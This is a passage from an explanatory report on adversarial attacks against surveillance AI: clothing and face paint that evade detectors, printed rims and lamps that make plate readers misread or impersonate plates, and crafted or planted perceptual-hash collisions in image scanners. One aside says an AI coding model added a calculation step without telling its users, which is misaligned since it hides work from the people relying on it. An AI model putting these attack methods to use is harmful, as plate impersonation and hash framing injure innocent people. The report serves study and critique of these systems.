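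A design can also score badly on one measure because it was built for another. In their simulations, Zhou and colleagues tested an attack that other researchers had built to confuse trackers by deleting some boxes and adding false ones. It hid the walker in only 28.6 per cent of frames, the worst result of the five designs, but this is little evidence of how well it would corrupt a tracker's records.

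### Cameras that see heat

Ordinary ink changes how a surface reflects visible light but barely alters the heat it gives off, which is what a thermal camera detects. Someone in a printed shirt therefore still shows up as a warm human shape. Surveillance systems often use thermal cameras at night and sometimes pair them with ordinary ones, which makes a purely printed pattern much less useful. Earlier researchers tried to fool thermal cameras with heated bulbs, special clothing and stickers.

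Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, built a T-shirt that attacks both ordinary and thermal cameras. The paper appeared at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in June 2026. The shirt normally looks plain black. When the wearer switches it on, a power bank warms silicone pads inside the fabric to about 30 °C. The heat turns the black surface dye transparent, uncovering a coloured pattern, while the warm pads form a second pattern visible only to thermal cameras. The change takes about 50 seconds.

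The team first added the patterns digitally to standard collections of photographs, covering at most 30 per cent of each body. In one visible-light collection, the coloured pattern cut detections of people by 54.4 per cent for YOLOv3, 49.9 for YOLOv5, 46.8 for Faster R-CNN and 38.4 for DETR. The 2019 cardboard design cut them by 25.2 to 34.6 per cent on the same pictures. In thermal pictures, the heat pattern cut detections by 80.2 to 88.6 per cent.

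Long and colleagues claim a success rate above 80 per cent for the real shirt. That would be surprising in visible light, because printed clothes usually do worse than their simulated versions. One possible explanation is that the team made shirts only from its ten best patterns. But the claim is hard to assess, because the paper illustrates the trials with stills from a lift, a shopping centre and a street without giving the number of wearers, clips or frames.

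The team reports that the shirt hid its wearer from both cameras at up to 30 metres and at viewing angles of up to 35 degrees. Farther away, the coloured pattern becomes too small and blurred to work, but the heat pattern still works. Someone walking past a camera instead of towards it will soon exceed the 35-degree limit. The dye turns clear at around 30 °C, so a hot afternoon might expose the pattern even without the battery.

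### Is it the pattern or the covering?

Clothes can confuse a detector even without a printed pattern. A long robe hides the legs and a brimmed hat hides the face from cameras above, so a detector that relies on those cues may miss the person whatever the fabric looks like. To separate the pattern's effect from the garment's, researchers can use a plain-garment control. They film the same people from the same places in a single-colour garment of the same cut, then subtract its score from the patterned garment's.

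In an invented example, a detector misses 5 out of 100 people in everyday clothes, 40 in a plain black robe and 70 in a patterned robe. A designer who doesn't test the plain robe can report 70 per cent evasion, or a gain of 65 percentage points over everyday clothes. But the robe itself accounts for 35 of those points, and the pattern adds the other 30.

The heated T-shirt serves as its own control, because it is plain black when the power is off. In one demonstration by Long and colleagues, the detectors found the wearer of the unheated shirt with a confidence of 0.85 in visible light and 0.84 in infrared. Both scores fell below 0.4 once the pattern appeared. This is good evidence that the pattern caused the drop in that demonstration, but the paper would have been much stronger with the same comparison over a few hundred clips.

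Zhou and colleagues did not film a plain outfit, but their other results suggest that one might have hidden its wearer fairly often. In their simulations, the camera elevation ranged from 40 to 70 degrees, and all four rival designs worked better at higher angles. The tracker attack hid the walker in 7 per cent of frames at 40 degrees and 52 per cent at 70. The most likely reason is that YOLOv3 has trouble detecting people from steeply above, whatever they are wearing. The team reports an elevation of 65 degrees, plus or minus ten, in its real trials.

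In those real trials, the full design evaded detection in about 86 per cent of frames. The nearest thing to a control, a print that the team designed without simulated cloth, still did so in 56.6 per cent, so the full design gained only about 30 points over it. The pattern's true contribution could be larger, because the poorer print was also designed to fool the detector. It is similarly unclear how much the hat's pattern matters. Evasion fell by 24.5 points without the hat, and Zhou and colleagues reasonably suggest that detectors rely heavily on the head, but nobody tested a plain hat.

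A wearer may not care whether the cut or the print does the hiding. Plain cloth is cheaper, though.

### Painted faces

The live face recognition that British police use detects faces directly, so a shirt that defeats a person detector should do nothing against it. The pattern has to be on or near the face. CV Dazzle, a project by the artist Adam Harvey, used make-up and striking hairstyles to break up the features that face detectors looked for. According to Domus' *Designing privacy* (2023), Harvey presents it as a strategy that has to fit a particular algorithm and a particular face, and warns against treating it as a finished product.

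Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, looked for a single pattern that would work on every face. They considered only bold stripes and chevrons, which a helper can paint on in five to ten minutes. They tested ten face recognition models on 1,120 photographs of 20 people, taken in five poses and at two distances. As a control, like a plain garment in a clothing test, they used a random pattern in the same kind of paint. They also ran a simulated version, using an image generator to add the patterns to 92 existing photographs.

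| Face | Average accuracy in simulation | Average accuracy on real faces |
|---|---|---|
| Unpainted | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Random pattern | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Best chevron pattern | 26.2% | 80.2% |

On real faces, the chevrons lowered the models' scores by 19.3 points. Random paint lowered them by 4.6, which leaves 14.7 for the design. Without the random pattern for comparison, the team would have overstated the design's effect by nearly a third. The simulation was much further off, predicting a fall of 73 points. But it ranked the patterns correctly, so it may still save work in choosing which ones to paint.

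Accuracy also varied widely between models. It fell to 48.7 and 55.3 per cent on two versions of FaceNet, an older model, but stayed above 90 per cent on five of the ten models. Some of the test conditions made it harder for the paint to prevent recognition. The lighting was good, all the photographs of a person came from the same day, and the team had tuned each model's threshold to those conditions.

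Several volunteers reported that their phones wouldn't unlock while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that phones require an unusually close match, and that the paint might work better against a search through a very large collection of faces. This is plausible, since a larger collection requires a stricter threshold, which makes evasion easier.

### Thirty-one million tests and a Toyota

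In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist in Kansas City, presented a much larger search for patterns, called noRecognition, at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. According to TechSpot, the project began as a small laboratory for defeating individual open-source detectors and grew into a program that generates and improves patterns by itself. By the time of the talk, Swearingen had run about 31 million tests on computers. Most of the work was still simulation two months earlier, when *No Recognition* (Wilmore, 2026) described it. Swearingen took pictures of people in plain clothes, replaced the clothes with one pattern after another, and recorded how the models responded.

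Press reports tended to make the result sound complete. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* says the brand promises patterns good enough to scramble 11 models. But in the same article, Swearingen says he has beaten every model he has tested with different patterns, and is still looking for "that one pattern that works across many models at once". The difference matters because someone wearing a single pattern may pass cameras that run different models.

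Of the 11 models, five find people, four find faces and two recognise faces, according to *DarkCogswell*, an account of the project's research on the amateur radio blog hamradio.my. One of the five person detectors came from the firmware of a commercial surveillance camera already in use. It is the most informative of the 11 targets because an attack can be tested on it directly, without relying on results from a substitute model to carry over.

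Simulated garments with full coverage escaped detection by the model from the real camera in 148 of 240 tests (61.7 per cent), and by YOLOv5, a common open-source detector, in 90 per cent. The tests against the camera's model were the most realistic in the account. That model still detected the wearer nearly two times in five, even though the pattern had not yet been printed on cloth, which creases.

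The methods that hamradio.my describes are more careful than the publicity. The project scores its patterns on people who were not used in the search, which is vital when a program tries millions of patterns. If a mediocre pattern has an even chance of hiding a person in any one picture, about one such pattern in 5,000 will hide the person in at least 18 of 20 pictures by luck. A search through a million of them would therefore find about 200 that look at least 90 per cent effective, and only a test on new pictures would show that they are not.

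As a control, the project also uses a solid black garment that covers the same area, and subtracts its score from the pattern's. In the blog's example, a pattern scores 65 per cent and a black garment scores 10, which leaves 55 points for the pattern. However, the blog gives no control score for the 61.7 per cent result. The pattern would account for 51.7 points of that result if black cloth scored 10 there too, but only 21.7 if black cloth over the whole body scored 40.

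Bitdefender reports that Swearingen wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns for the public demonstration. The target was a camera made by Flock Safety, whose licence plate readers stand along many American roads. Carscoops (2026), a car news site, wrote in an August headline that Flock's cameras "Couldn't Tell It Was A Car".

Carscoops was less positive in September, when it reported on a longer trial that Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, had filmed with noRecognition's help. According to that report, the camera identified the Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90 per cent confidence when the car had no wrap. Swearingen said that the camera saves a picture only if its confidence reaches 75 per cent, so the wrap had to lower it by more than 15 points. The camera still detected the car when the bodywork was covered, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference.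 The camera failed to trigger only after the team had also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

Plain vinyl might also have hidden the car, just as a plain robe might hide a person, because windows are part of what makes a car recognizable. The report mentions no trial with plain vinyl over the same glass. The camera also seems to use cues that a wrap doesn't change, including the wheels and the car's heat. The trial did show that a Flock camera can miss a car in full view, but noRecognition took part in it, and there seems to have been no independent test of the car or the clothes by early December. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, described promising results with "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use".

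### What a buyer gets

Clothes of this kind have been on sale for some years. The Italian label Cap_able knits animals, people and other shapes into its fabric, hoping the software will detect those instead of the wearer. Its founder, Rachele Didero, got the idea while talking to an engineer friend who had been working on adversarial patches, according to The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe*.

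A reviewer for Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* tried several commercial garments. They easily evaded an Imou security camera's person detection but failed against a program that recognises body poses. Prices ran from 8 dollars for a mask to 770 dollars for Cap_able's most expensive piece. Experts had warned that the effect varies from system to system and fades as the software changes. The reviewer's results fit the first part of that warning. Shoppers can't find out which software a given street camera runs.

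Sellers can try to keep their patterns working longer. According to Fast Company Middle East, noRecognition keeps its strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their models on them, and it planned runs of only 50 of each item, with a separate pattern for each buyer. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the patterns. It can't last long if the clothes become popular, because every wearer who walks past a camera gives the operator a sample.

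Designers often claim less than the articles about them do. Swearingen told Wilmore that the wearer is "still on video" and that the aim is to stop the software from logging who walked by and when. A person watching the screen will still see the wearer, and a better detector will detect them if the operator keeps the footage and searches it again next year. At most, a seller can honestly promise that the garment makes certain software less likely to flag the wearer at the time, from certain angles and distances. Even that claim needs to be supported by a comparison with a plain garment.

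Sceptics add that the clothes may attract the attention their wearers want to avoid. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) compared them to full camouflage in a supermarket. The objection is strong for a lone wearer in chevrons or a car in a psychedelic wrap. It is weaker for the heated T-shirt, which looks ordinary until its wearer needs it, and for the scarf Swearingen hopes to make, which a person in the next seat wouldn't find unusual. It also matters less at a protest, where the worry that led to noRecognition was that surveillance systems would automatically list everyone who came.

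Both privacy campaigners and militaries are interested in these methods. The Luxembourg Army paid for the face-paint study, and several of the heated shirt's inventors work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe their paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive, and they don't claim that it makes anyone anonymous. They write that covering the face is usually a simpler and more effective way to stay anonymous.

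## Can a licence plate reader be made to read the wrong plate?

Unlike a pedestrian, who can cover their face, a driver has to display a number that anyone can read. The wrapped Toyota was meant to get round this by stopping the camera from detecting a car at all. Most attacks on plate readers instead leave the plate legible to people and try to fool the software.

### Finding the plate, then reading it

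A plate reader works in two stages. First, a detector searches the picture for a plate and draws a box round it. The software then crops the picture to that box, stretches the crop to a fixed size and passes it to a text recogniser, which turns it into a string of characters. Older recognisers split the cropped image into single characters and classify each one, while newer ones read the whole image at once.

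The recogniser reads only what is inside the detector's box, so a badly drawn box can cause a misreading. If the box cuts off the last character, that character is lost. If the box is too large, each character gets fewer pixels. Suppose the recogniser takes pictures 140 pixels wide and the plate has seven characters. A tight box gives each character 20 pixels. A box one and a half times as wide as the plate gives each character about 13, and the rest of the picture shows the bumper and whatever else surrounds the plate.

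### A rim for under 100 dollars

Kalidasu and Ganapathy designed a printed border that exploits this second kind of error. The border, called SPAR (Street-legal Physical Adversarial Rim), is a paper poster mounted between the plate and the car, so that it sticks out on all sides and covers none of the plate. They designed it to attack fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader, and assumed that the attacker has the program's code and internal weights (a white-box attack) but can't touch the camera or its computer when driving past.

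The team searched for a pattern that would lower the detector's confidence, stretch the detector's box to include the whole rim, and push the recogniser towards a wrong string. Stretching the box meant that the recogniser would also process the shapes printed on the rim. The team made one rim for disruption, where any error was enough, and another for impersonation, where the program had to output one chosen number that differed from the real one by two characters. The finished rims contained shapes resembling "w", "3" and "M". Kalidasu and Ganapathy think these shapes work by imitating the features that the recogniser uses to tell characters apart.

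None of this took much money or data. The team photographed their car 300 times around town at different hours, and one person marked the corners of the plate in every picture within several hours. They used 240 of the pictures for the search and kept the rest for checking. Printing cost about 50 dollars, and the whole attack, not counting the tests, came to less than 100. Two AI models from 2025, ChatGPT 5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote all the code from general instructions. They also suggested the two techniques that turned out to matter most, the smoothness term and the warping of the rim to match the camera angle. (One model added a further step to the calculation without telling its users.)

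In the tests, a drone photographed the plate in full sun from 1 to 10 metres away and up to 3.5 metres above the ground. A person with a phone then photographed it from 1.5 to 15 metres away and up to 6 metres to either side, in full sun, at dusk, under dim street lights and at night with a flash.

| Test | Fall in correct reads (disruption rim) | Read as the chosen plate (impersonation rim) |
|---|---|---|
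| All physical tests | 49.2% | 13.8% |
| Best light for each rim | 60.0% (full sun) | 17.8% (dusk) |
| Rim added to photographs by computer | 72.5% | 15.9% |

The paper's figures of 60 and 18 per cent therefore come from two different rims in two different kinds of light. They are also relative falls, so if the program reads 50 photographs in 100 correctly without a rim, a 60 per cent fall leaves 20. The program often failed even without a rim because many of the pictures were taken from far away. Its accuracy depended heavily on distance and hardly at all on angle, and neither rim changed this pattern much.

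Both rims did badly at night with a flash. A plate reflects light back at its source, but the rims were paper, so the characters shone out against a dark rim. The disruption rim raised the rate of correct reads by 35 per cent. Kalidasu and Ganapathy's explanation is that the program mainly struggled to find the plate in the dark, and a rim designed to attract a large box helped it do so. They suggest printing the rim on reflective sheeting but haven't tried it. This failure could matter a good deal on real roads, because many plate readers light the plate with infrared lamps, and the team did not test infrared cameras.

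All these tests compared the patterned rim with no rim, not with a plain or randomly patterned one, so it's hard to say how much of the damage the pattern did. The team also redesigned the disruption rim without the smoothness term, and in computer tests this version allowed 98.7 per cent more correct reads than the full design. Since the full design had cut correct reads by 72.5 per cent, the weaker rim must still have cut them by about 45 per cent. It was also designed to fool the program, so it isn't a true control, but the result makes it worth ruling out that any busy border round a plate would reduce correct reads. The impersonation results are less open to this doubt, because a random border would hardly ever produce one particular wrong number, and impersonation almost completely failed without the smoothness term.

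### Lights, mud and edited pictures

Earlier attacks often had much higher reported success rates, mostly under easier conditions. In *RoLMA* (2019), Zha, Meng and colleagues shone small LED lamps on a plate to fool HyperLPR, another open-source reader whose internals they knew. They filmed a stationary car from 2 to 3 metres away. After they discarded the blurred frames, HyperLPR misread 843 of the remaining 922 (91.4 per cent). In their examples, it read a B as a 2.

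Zha and colleagues also tested randomly placed spots of light, a control that the rim study lacks. Of 2,000 pictures of plates with random spots, only 1.9 per cent fooled the software, compared with 97.3 per cent when they computed the spots to cause a misreading of any kind. In a survey with 101 usable replies, participants read the altered plates correctly 93.6 per cent of the time, and most of those who noticed the spots attributed them to natural light or the car's own lamps.

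Other designs change the surface of the plate. Purnekar (2026) printed altered plates that attack the detector, and reports success rates of 63 to 65 per cent in physical tests. *Black-box Adversarial Attack on License Plate Recognition System* describes a method that uses plain black blocks that could pass for mud. The method requires only the software's output and confidence scores, not knowledge of its internals. The researchers tested it in a laboratory and in real settings, and found that some of the altered plates also worked against commercial software.

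A driver could physically use lamps, mud or a printed plate, but many of the other attacks in the literature change the digital picture after the camera has taken it. *Adversarial attacks on license plate recognition systems* (2020) describes changes of this kind that fooled HyperLPR and, in some examples, a reader made by the Chinese company Baidu. A driver passing a roadside camera cannot edit its pictures. Somebody who has broken into the system could, but they could probably alter or delete the stored plate number instead.

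*On the feasibility of attacking Thai LPR systems with adversarial examples* (Jiamsuchon, Suaboot and Rattanavipanon, 2023) describes an attack with a slightly different access problem. To find changes that make the reader misread a plate, the attack has to submit one picture after another to the reader and check each output. A car park that displays the number it has read at the barrier gives a driver that output, but far too slowly for this search. The researchers hoped that a driver would eventually copy the changes onto a real plate, but they tested them only on 100 computer-generated pictures.

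### Becoming another car

If a plate reader fails to find a plate, its operator loses a record, but if it reads the plate as somebody else's, the false record may leave another driver with the toll bill, the parking charge or a visit from the police. Zha and colleagues describe an attacker who enters a car park under a registered user's plate number, so that the user is charged the fee. Because impersonation harms someone who has nothing to do with the surveillance, it is much harder to defend as privacy protection.

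A wrong number is also less likely to be noticed if it has a valid format. Software can reject a number that is missing a digit, or one that the authorities have never issued, and send the picture to a person. Jiamsuchon and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if it produced a false number in the correct Thai format of two consonants and four digits, though any such number would do. When the attack aimed at a single target number, it succeeded on 70 per cent of the plates. When it tried ten target numbers in that format and kept the result that looked most like the original, the rate rose to 91 per cent.

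An attacker can more easily get a plate misread as somebody else's than as a particular person's. Plates with three letters and four digits allow about 176 million numbers, of which about 5,000 differ from any given plate in exactly two places. An attacker limited to two changes could look for a suitable victim among those 5,000, but the chance that a specific enemy's number is among them is about one in 35,000. Some of the 5,000 would also be out of reach, since Zha and colleagues found that certain characters can't be misread as certain others.

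SPAR's impersonation rate of 13.8 per cent also looks rather low for practical use. If each camera relies on a single picture, a driver who passes ten cameras would be recorded under the false number once or twice. Many of the other reads might be correct, so an investigator who compared the records could find both numbers on the same route a few minutes apart, which is more suspicious than either number alone.

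Anyone who looks at the photograph can see the error, because the rim and the lamps leave the real number readable. According to Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, Flock, whose cameras featured in the Toyota trial, says it trains officers to compare the plate in the picture with the one they are looking for, but police have stopped innocent drivers after ordinary partial matches. Officers check only when there is an alert. If the false number isn't on any list, the record goes into the database and probably nobody looks at it.

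### One car, one plate, one program

Kalidasu and Ganapathy designed their rims for one car, one plate and one program, and they don't claim that the designs would work on any other. They took still photographs from fixed points, whereas a roadside camera may get several frames of a moving car and combine the results. The disruption rim also lowered the confidence of a larger version of the detector, by 14.2 per cent compared with 20.5 per cent for the version they had attacked, though the two versions are closely related. They chose not to test commercial readers or release their software because they didn't want to help people attack systems in use.

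Newer work suggests that the weakness extends beyond one open-source program. In *CIAplates*, Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2026) fooled OpenALPR, Plate Recognizer and Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model that reads text in pictures, by changing less than 6.2 per cent of the area of a digital licence plate. These plates are electronic-paper displays that some American drivers can buy in place of metal ones. They tested the attack on a test bed and in real-world conditions. The attack requires control of the display, but researchers at the security firm IOActive have already hacked a popular brand, according to Popular Science's *Researchers hack digital license plates, demonstrating way to evade tolls and cops*. Someone with that control could display a different number, but with the subtler attack a police officer following the car would still see the right one.

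Even if a reader gets the plate wrong, the car isn't anonymous. Flock also records decals, bumper stickers and roof racks, and lets police search by them without a full plate number. Flock called this a "Vehicle Fingerprint" in a 2024 presentation quoted in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (Schneier, 2026). Police can also use the system to find vehicles that travel together. A misread still prevents an automatic alert for the plate, which may be enough to get a driver past a camera. It is much less useful against an investigator who knows what the car looks like, and who could also search for a poster covered in strange lettering.

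### Is the rim legal?

Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their rim is legal in Texas. State law forbids an illuminated device, sticker or "other insignia" that makes a plate harder to read, which would rule out the LED attack. It also forbids coatings and coverings, but the rim sits behind the plate and hides none of it. The researchers cite court rulings that penalise frames only when they cover part of the plate.

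One of their precedents, *United States v. Granado* (2002), is weaker than it sounds. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that a frame alone did not break the law "under the facts of this case", but Texas changed the statute the next year. In *United States v. Contreras-Trevino* (2006), the same court said that the change had undermined *Granado* and that a frame could count as a covering. The frame in the 2006 case hid part of the word "TEXAS", though, so the decision does not show that a rim that hides nothing is illegal.

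The current wording is a bigger problem. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2195*, in force since September 2023, the ban covers coatings, coverings and any "other material" that "distorts angular visibility or detectability". Kalidasu and Ganapathy's summary of the clause omits "other material". A prosecutor could argue that a rim designed to lower a plate detector's confidence plainly distorts detectability. The defence could reply that the law concerns a plate that "has" such material, while the rim is attached to the car. The frame cases were decided on what an officer could see, so they don't settle whether detectability by software counts. I would call the rim's legality arguable at most.

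Florida's broader wording forbids attaching material "onto or around" a plate if the material interferes with the plate's detectability or with "the ability to record" any detail on it. The Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025) made a knowing violation a misdemeanour instead of a traffic infraction, effective 1 October 2025. It also made buying or possessing a device designed to obscure a plate a crime, with heavier penalties for selling one and a felony charge for using one to help commit a crime or escape arrest.

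Ban the Cams' *Florida Criminalizes License Plate Obscuring, Expanding the State's Surveillance Grid* (2025) objects that the law, which supporters present as a road safety measure, guarantees companies such as Flock a clear view of every car. A driver with a printed rim might still have an argument in a Florida court, because the camera records the plate clearly but the software misreads it.

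## Can an image scanner be made to flag the wrong pictures?

A false match in an image scanner can do much more harm than a misread number plate, which may lead to a stranger getting a parking bill. The largest image scanners search for child sexual abuse material, and anyone they flag could lose an account and face a police investigation.

Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in many countries, so a company that scans for them can't simply keep copies for comparison. Organisations with legal permission hold the images instead, among them the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. They calculate a perceptual hash for each image and give companies a list of the hashes.

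### The matching rule

Let D, the distance between two codes, be the number of places in which they differ. The scanner flags a new picture x if its code H(x) lies within a threshold t of any code c on the list C:

min D(H(x), c) ≤ t, taken over every c in C.

Raising the threshold t makes this scanner flag more pictures because it acts when a distance is low, unlike a face matcher, which acts when a score is high.

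Suppose the codes have 12 bits, t is 2, and the list has a single entry, 101100100111.

| Picture | Code | Places that differ | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped copy of the listed picture | 101101100111 | 1 | Yes |
| Holiday photograph | 011010110001 | 7 | No |
| Photograph of a cat | 101100110101 | 2 | Yes |

The cat picture is a collision, an unrelated picture whose code happens to match the entry. Of the 4,096 possible codes, 79 differ from the entry in at most two places, so if unrelated pictures received codes at random, about one in 52 would match. Longer codes make such accidents much rarer but can't rule them out. A 96-bit code has about 8 × 10²⁸ possible values, but there are far more possible pictures than that, so an enormous number of them must share a code.

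Cryptographic hashes have collisions for the same reason, but nobody can find them in practice if the hash is good, because an attacker can't tell from the code whether an attempt came close. A perceptual hash has to give similar pictures similar codes, or it would miss cropped copies. An attacker can therefore change a picture slightly, check whether its code has moved closer to one on the list, and build on the changes that helped. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) call collisions unavoidable for this reason in *Bugs in our Pockets*, a critique of client-side scanning by 14 security researchers.

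### Apple's plan for the iPhone

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs as their owners uploaded them to iCloud Photos. The phones would use a perceptual hash called NeuralHash, which *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) later examined. NeuralHash shrinks a picture to 360 by 360 pixels, and a neural network turns the result into a list of 128 numbers. Each of 96 fixed tests then produces one bit of the code, depending on which side of a dividing plane the list falls. Two pictures matched only if all 96 bits agreed, so t was zero. Edited copies could still match because the network gave a picture and its cropped version nearly the same 128 numbers.

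Apple (2021) planned several safeguards. Apple would add a code to the list only if child safety organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions had supplied it. The phone could not determine whether a picture had matched, and Apple's servers could open the matches only once an account had more than a set number, initially 30. The servers would then check low-resolution copies of those pictures with a second, independent hash, and Apple's staff would look at any that still matched before reporting anyone. Every iPhone would carry the same list, and Apple would publish a short fingerprint of it so that users and auditors could check for changes.

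These measures worked well against accidental false matches. When Apple compared 100 million ordinary photographs with NCMEC's list, it found three false matches. For planning, it assumed a rate of one in a million, which is about 33 times higher, though Apple described the safety margin as two orders of magnitude. At that rate, a library of five million photographs would contain five false matches on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be about one in 35 trillion. This calculation assumes that false matches are independent accidents, so it doesn't apply if somebody creates them deliberately.

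Researchers could try this before the launch because a version of NeuralHash was already in iOS 14, and they extracted it in barely two weeks. Abelson and colleagues report that within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had made several forced collisions and released a toolkit for making more.

Collisions also happen by accident. Abelson and colleagues show two pairs of unrelated pictures from ImageNet, a research collection of 14 million images, that have identical codes. If NeuralHash spread its codes evenly, the chance of finding even one such pair would be about one in 800 trillion. The codes must therefore bunch together, so their 96 bits give less protection than they would with an even spread.

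Apple delayed the launch and dropped the plan the following year. *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Apple later told a court it had done so to avoid risks to users' security and privacy. Two people who say that pictures of their childhood abuse circulated on iCloud sued Apple in 2024 for not using available technology to find such material. A California judge dismissed the case in July 2026 because American law largely shields online services from liability for what their users upload. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that the judge left it to lawmakers to act.

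### The outsider: harmless pictures with listed codes

An outsider can't change the hash or the list, but can craft a picture. Struppek and colleagues measured how often this works. They extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and used the codes of 20,580 photographs of dogs as a stand-in for the list. They then took 10,000 unrelated pictures and followed the gradient to alter each one until its code matched a dog's, while keeping it as close as possible to the original. They succeeded with 90.8 per cent. Most of the altered pictures had patches of odd colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice. (Apple said that NeuralHash "is not an ML classifier", but it contains a neural network, and that is enough to give an attacker a gradient.)

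For each picture, the researchers targeted the listed code that was already nearest. The 90.8 per cent is therefore the chance of matching any code on the list. Matching a particular code might be harder, but an attacker can get a person flagged by matching any of them.

A real attacker would also have to know some of the listed codes, and Apple planned to store them on phones only in encrypted form. Struppek and colleagues point out that anyone who already had banned pictures could calculate their codes and expect some of them to be on the list. Only people who handle such pictures or have access to the list, perhaps including governments, could therefore carry out the attack.

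The attacker could then frame someone by sending them the crafted pictures. Abelson and colleagues note that people already harass journalists by sending them real abuse pictures and then reporting them. A crafted picture is more insidious because the victim has no reason to delete it. Under Apple's plan, however, the victim would have had to save about 30 of them, and a reviewer would have seen that they were harmless. Framing is much more dangerous in a system that reports people automatically.

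Struppek and colleagues also describe a political use. In one of their examples, a photograph of a protest march is altered to have the same code as an unrelated picture. A government that could see the scanner's matches could spread photographs like this on social media and learn who had saved them.

Attackers can cause the opposite error too, by altering a banned picture so that the scanner misses it.

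### How many reviewers would a flood need?

An outsider may want to overwhelm the reviewers with false alarms, no matter who gets flagged, so that real cases have to wait. This is easier when the reviewers are already busy.

*Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (Jain, Creţu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that people send more than 4.5 billion images a day on the main encrypted platforms. Suppose one system scans 4.5 billion images a day and sends every flagged picture to a human reviewer, who takes ten seconds to judge each one and works seven hours a day.

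| False positive rate | Harmless pictures flagged each day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 million (Apple's test) | 135 | 1 |
| 1 in a million (Apple's planning figure) | 4,500 | 2 |
| 2,873 in a million (Jain and colleagues' ordinary scanner) | 12.9 million | about 5,100 |

The rates differ so widely mainly because the scanners are used for different tasks. Jain and colleagues set theirs to recognise copies even after heavy editing, and checked the pictures against a list of a million. For comparison, Facebook had about 15,000 moderators for all kinds of content when Abelson and colleagues wrote.

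Now suppose that the scanner makes one error in a million, so two reviewers are enough, and that attackers get 100,000 people to save the same crafted picture. That adds 278 hours of work, or about 40 reviewer-days. The operator could have software dismiss exact copies of pictures a reviewer has already cleared. The attackers would then need many different pictures, but a toolkit makes those easy to produce.

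Apple's threshold makes a flood harder to start and slower to clear. The attackers would have to get 30 crafted pictures into each account. If they did this to 100,000 accounts, a team of 50 reviewers would need 24 working days to look at all three million pictures. The reviewers couldn't safely clear an account after seeing a few harmless pictures, because someone with real abuse pictures could save crafted ones as cover. If the second hash rejected 99 per cent of the accounts, the same team would finish in about two hours. A flood would therefore have depended on whether the attackers could match the second hash as well.

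### The insider: turning visitors' phones into a camera

Someone who can add entries to the list doesn't need to craft anything for the victim to save. Hooda, Labunets and colleagues tested what a government could do with this access. They presented their paper, *Experimental Analyses of the Physical Surveillance Risks in Client-Side Content Scanning*, at the NDSS security conference in 2024.

In one hypothetical attack, a government wants to watch a place, such as a room where a whistleblower meets a journalist, but doesn't want to risk installing a camera. It collects photographs of the place, perhaps from a hotel's online tour, and plants codes that match them. When visitors take photographs there, their phones flag some of the pictures, and the government views them. It could get access through a law that makes the company hand over every match, or through an agent on the company's staff.

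One code can't match every photograph of a room, because a photograph taken from a different angle may get a very different code. Hooda and colleagues sorted the codes of their sample photographs into 1,000 clusters and planted the centre of each cluster. A visitor's photograph was then flagged if its code fell within the threshold of any centre. This method flagged about 47 per cent more photographs than planting 1,000 codes picked at random from the samples.

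The entries also have to get past the list-keeper. A government might force the keeper to insert them directly, and nobody can see from a bare code what it stands for. Otherwise it could submit banned pictures with small alterations that give them the codes it wants. The keeper's staff would see what looked like an ordinary submission. (The researchers used everyday ImageNet pictures in place of banned ones.)

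They planted 1,000 codes in a list of 500,000 (0.2 per cent). They tested two 256-bit hashes: Facebook's PDQ, which uses no neural network, and SSCD-Hash, which does.

| Place | Photographs exposed with SSCD-Hash | Photographs exposed with PDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 44.5% | 18.3% |
| Room 2 | 77.3% | 42.4% |
| Leaning Tower of Pisa | 29.9% | 12.8% |
| Stonehenge | 24.7% | 25.8% |
| Pyramids of Giza | 20.9% | 23.8% |
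| Lennon Wall, Prague | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Average | 36.2% | 23.7% |

Hooda and colleagues summarise this as surveillance rates above 30 per cent. The SSCD-Hash average is that high, but only because it includes the two rooms. At the four tourist sites, which were tested with Instagram users' photographs, the average was 24 per cent with SSCD-Hash and 20 per cent with PDQ. In the rooms, one researcher filmed about 45,000 frames as the attacker, and another scanned the same room with a different phone to produce the "visitor's" pictures. Ordinary visitors would probably take more pictures of each other and fewer of the furniture.

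People in the foreground hide the background that the planted codes describe. With SSCD-Hash, the share of photographs exposed fell from 65 per cent to 22 per cent when a person filled a quarter of the frame, and to zero when they filled more than about 35 per cent. Moving the furniture cut PDQ's rate by 65 per cent and SSCD-Hash's by 27 per cent. The attack therefore exposes only some photographs to the government, and it works worst on close portraits. Even so, exposing one photograph in four could be enough to show who was in a room.

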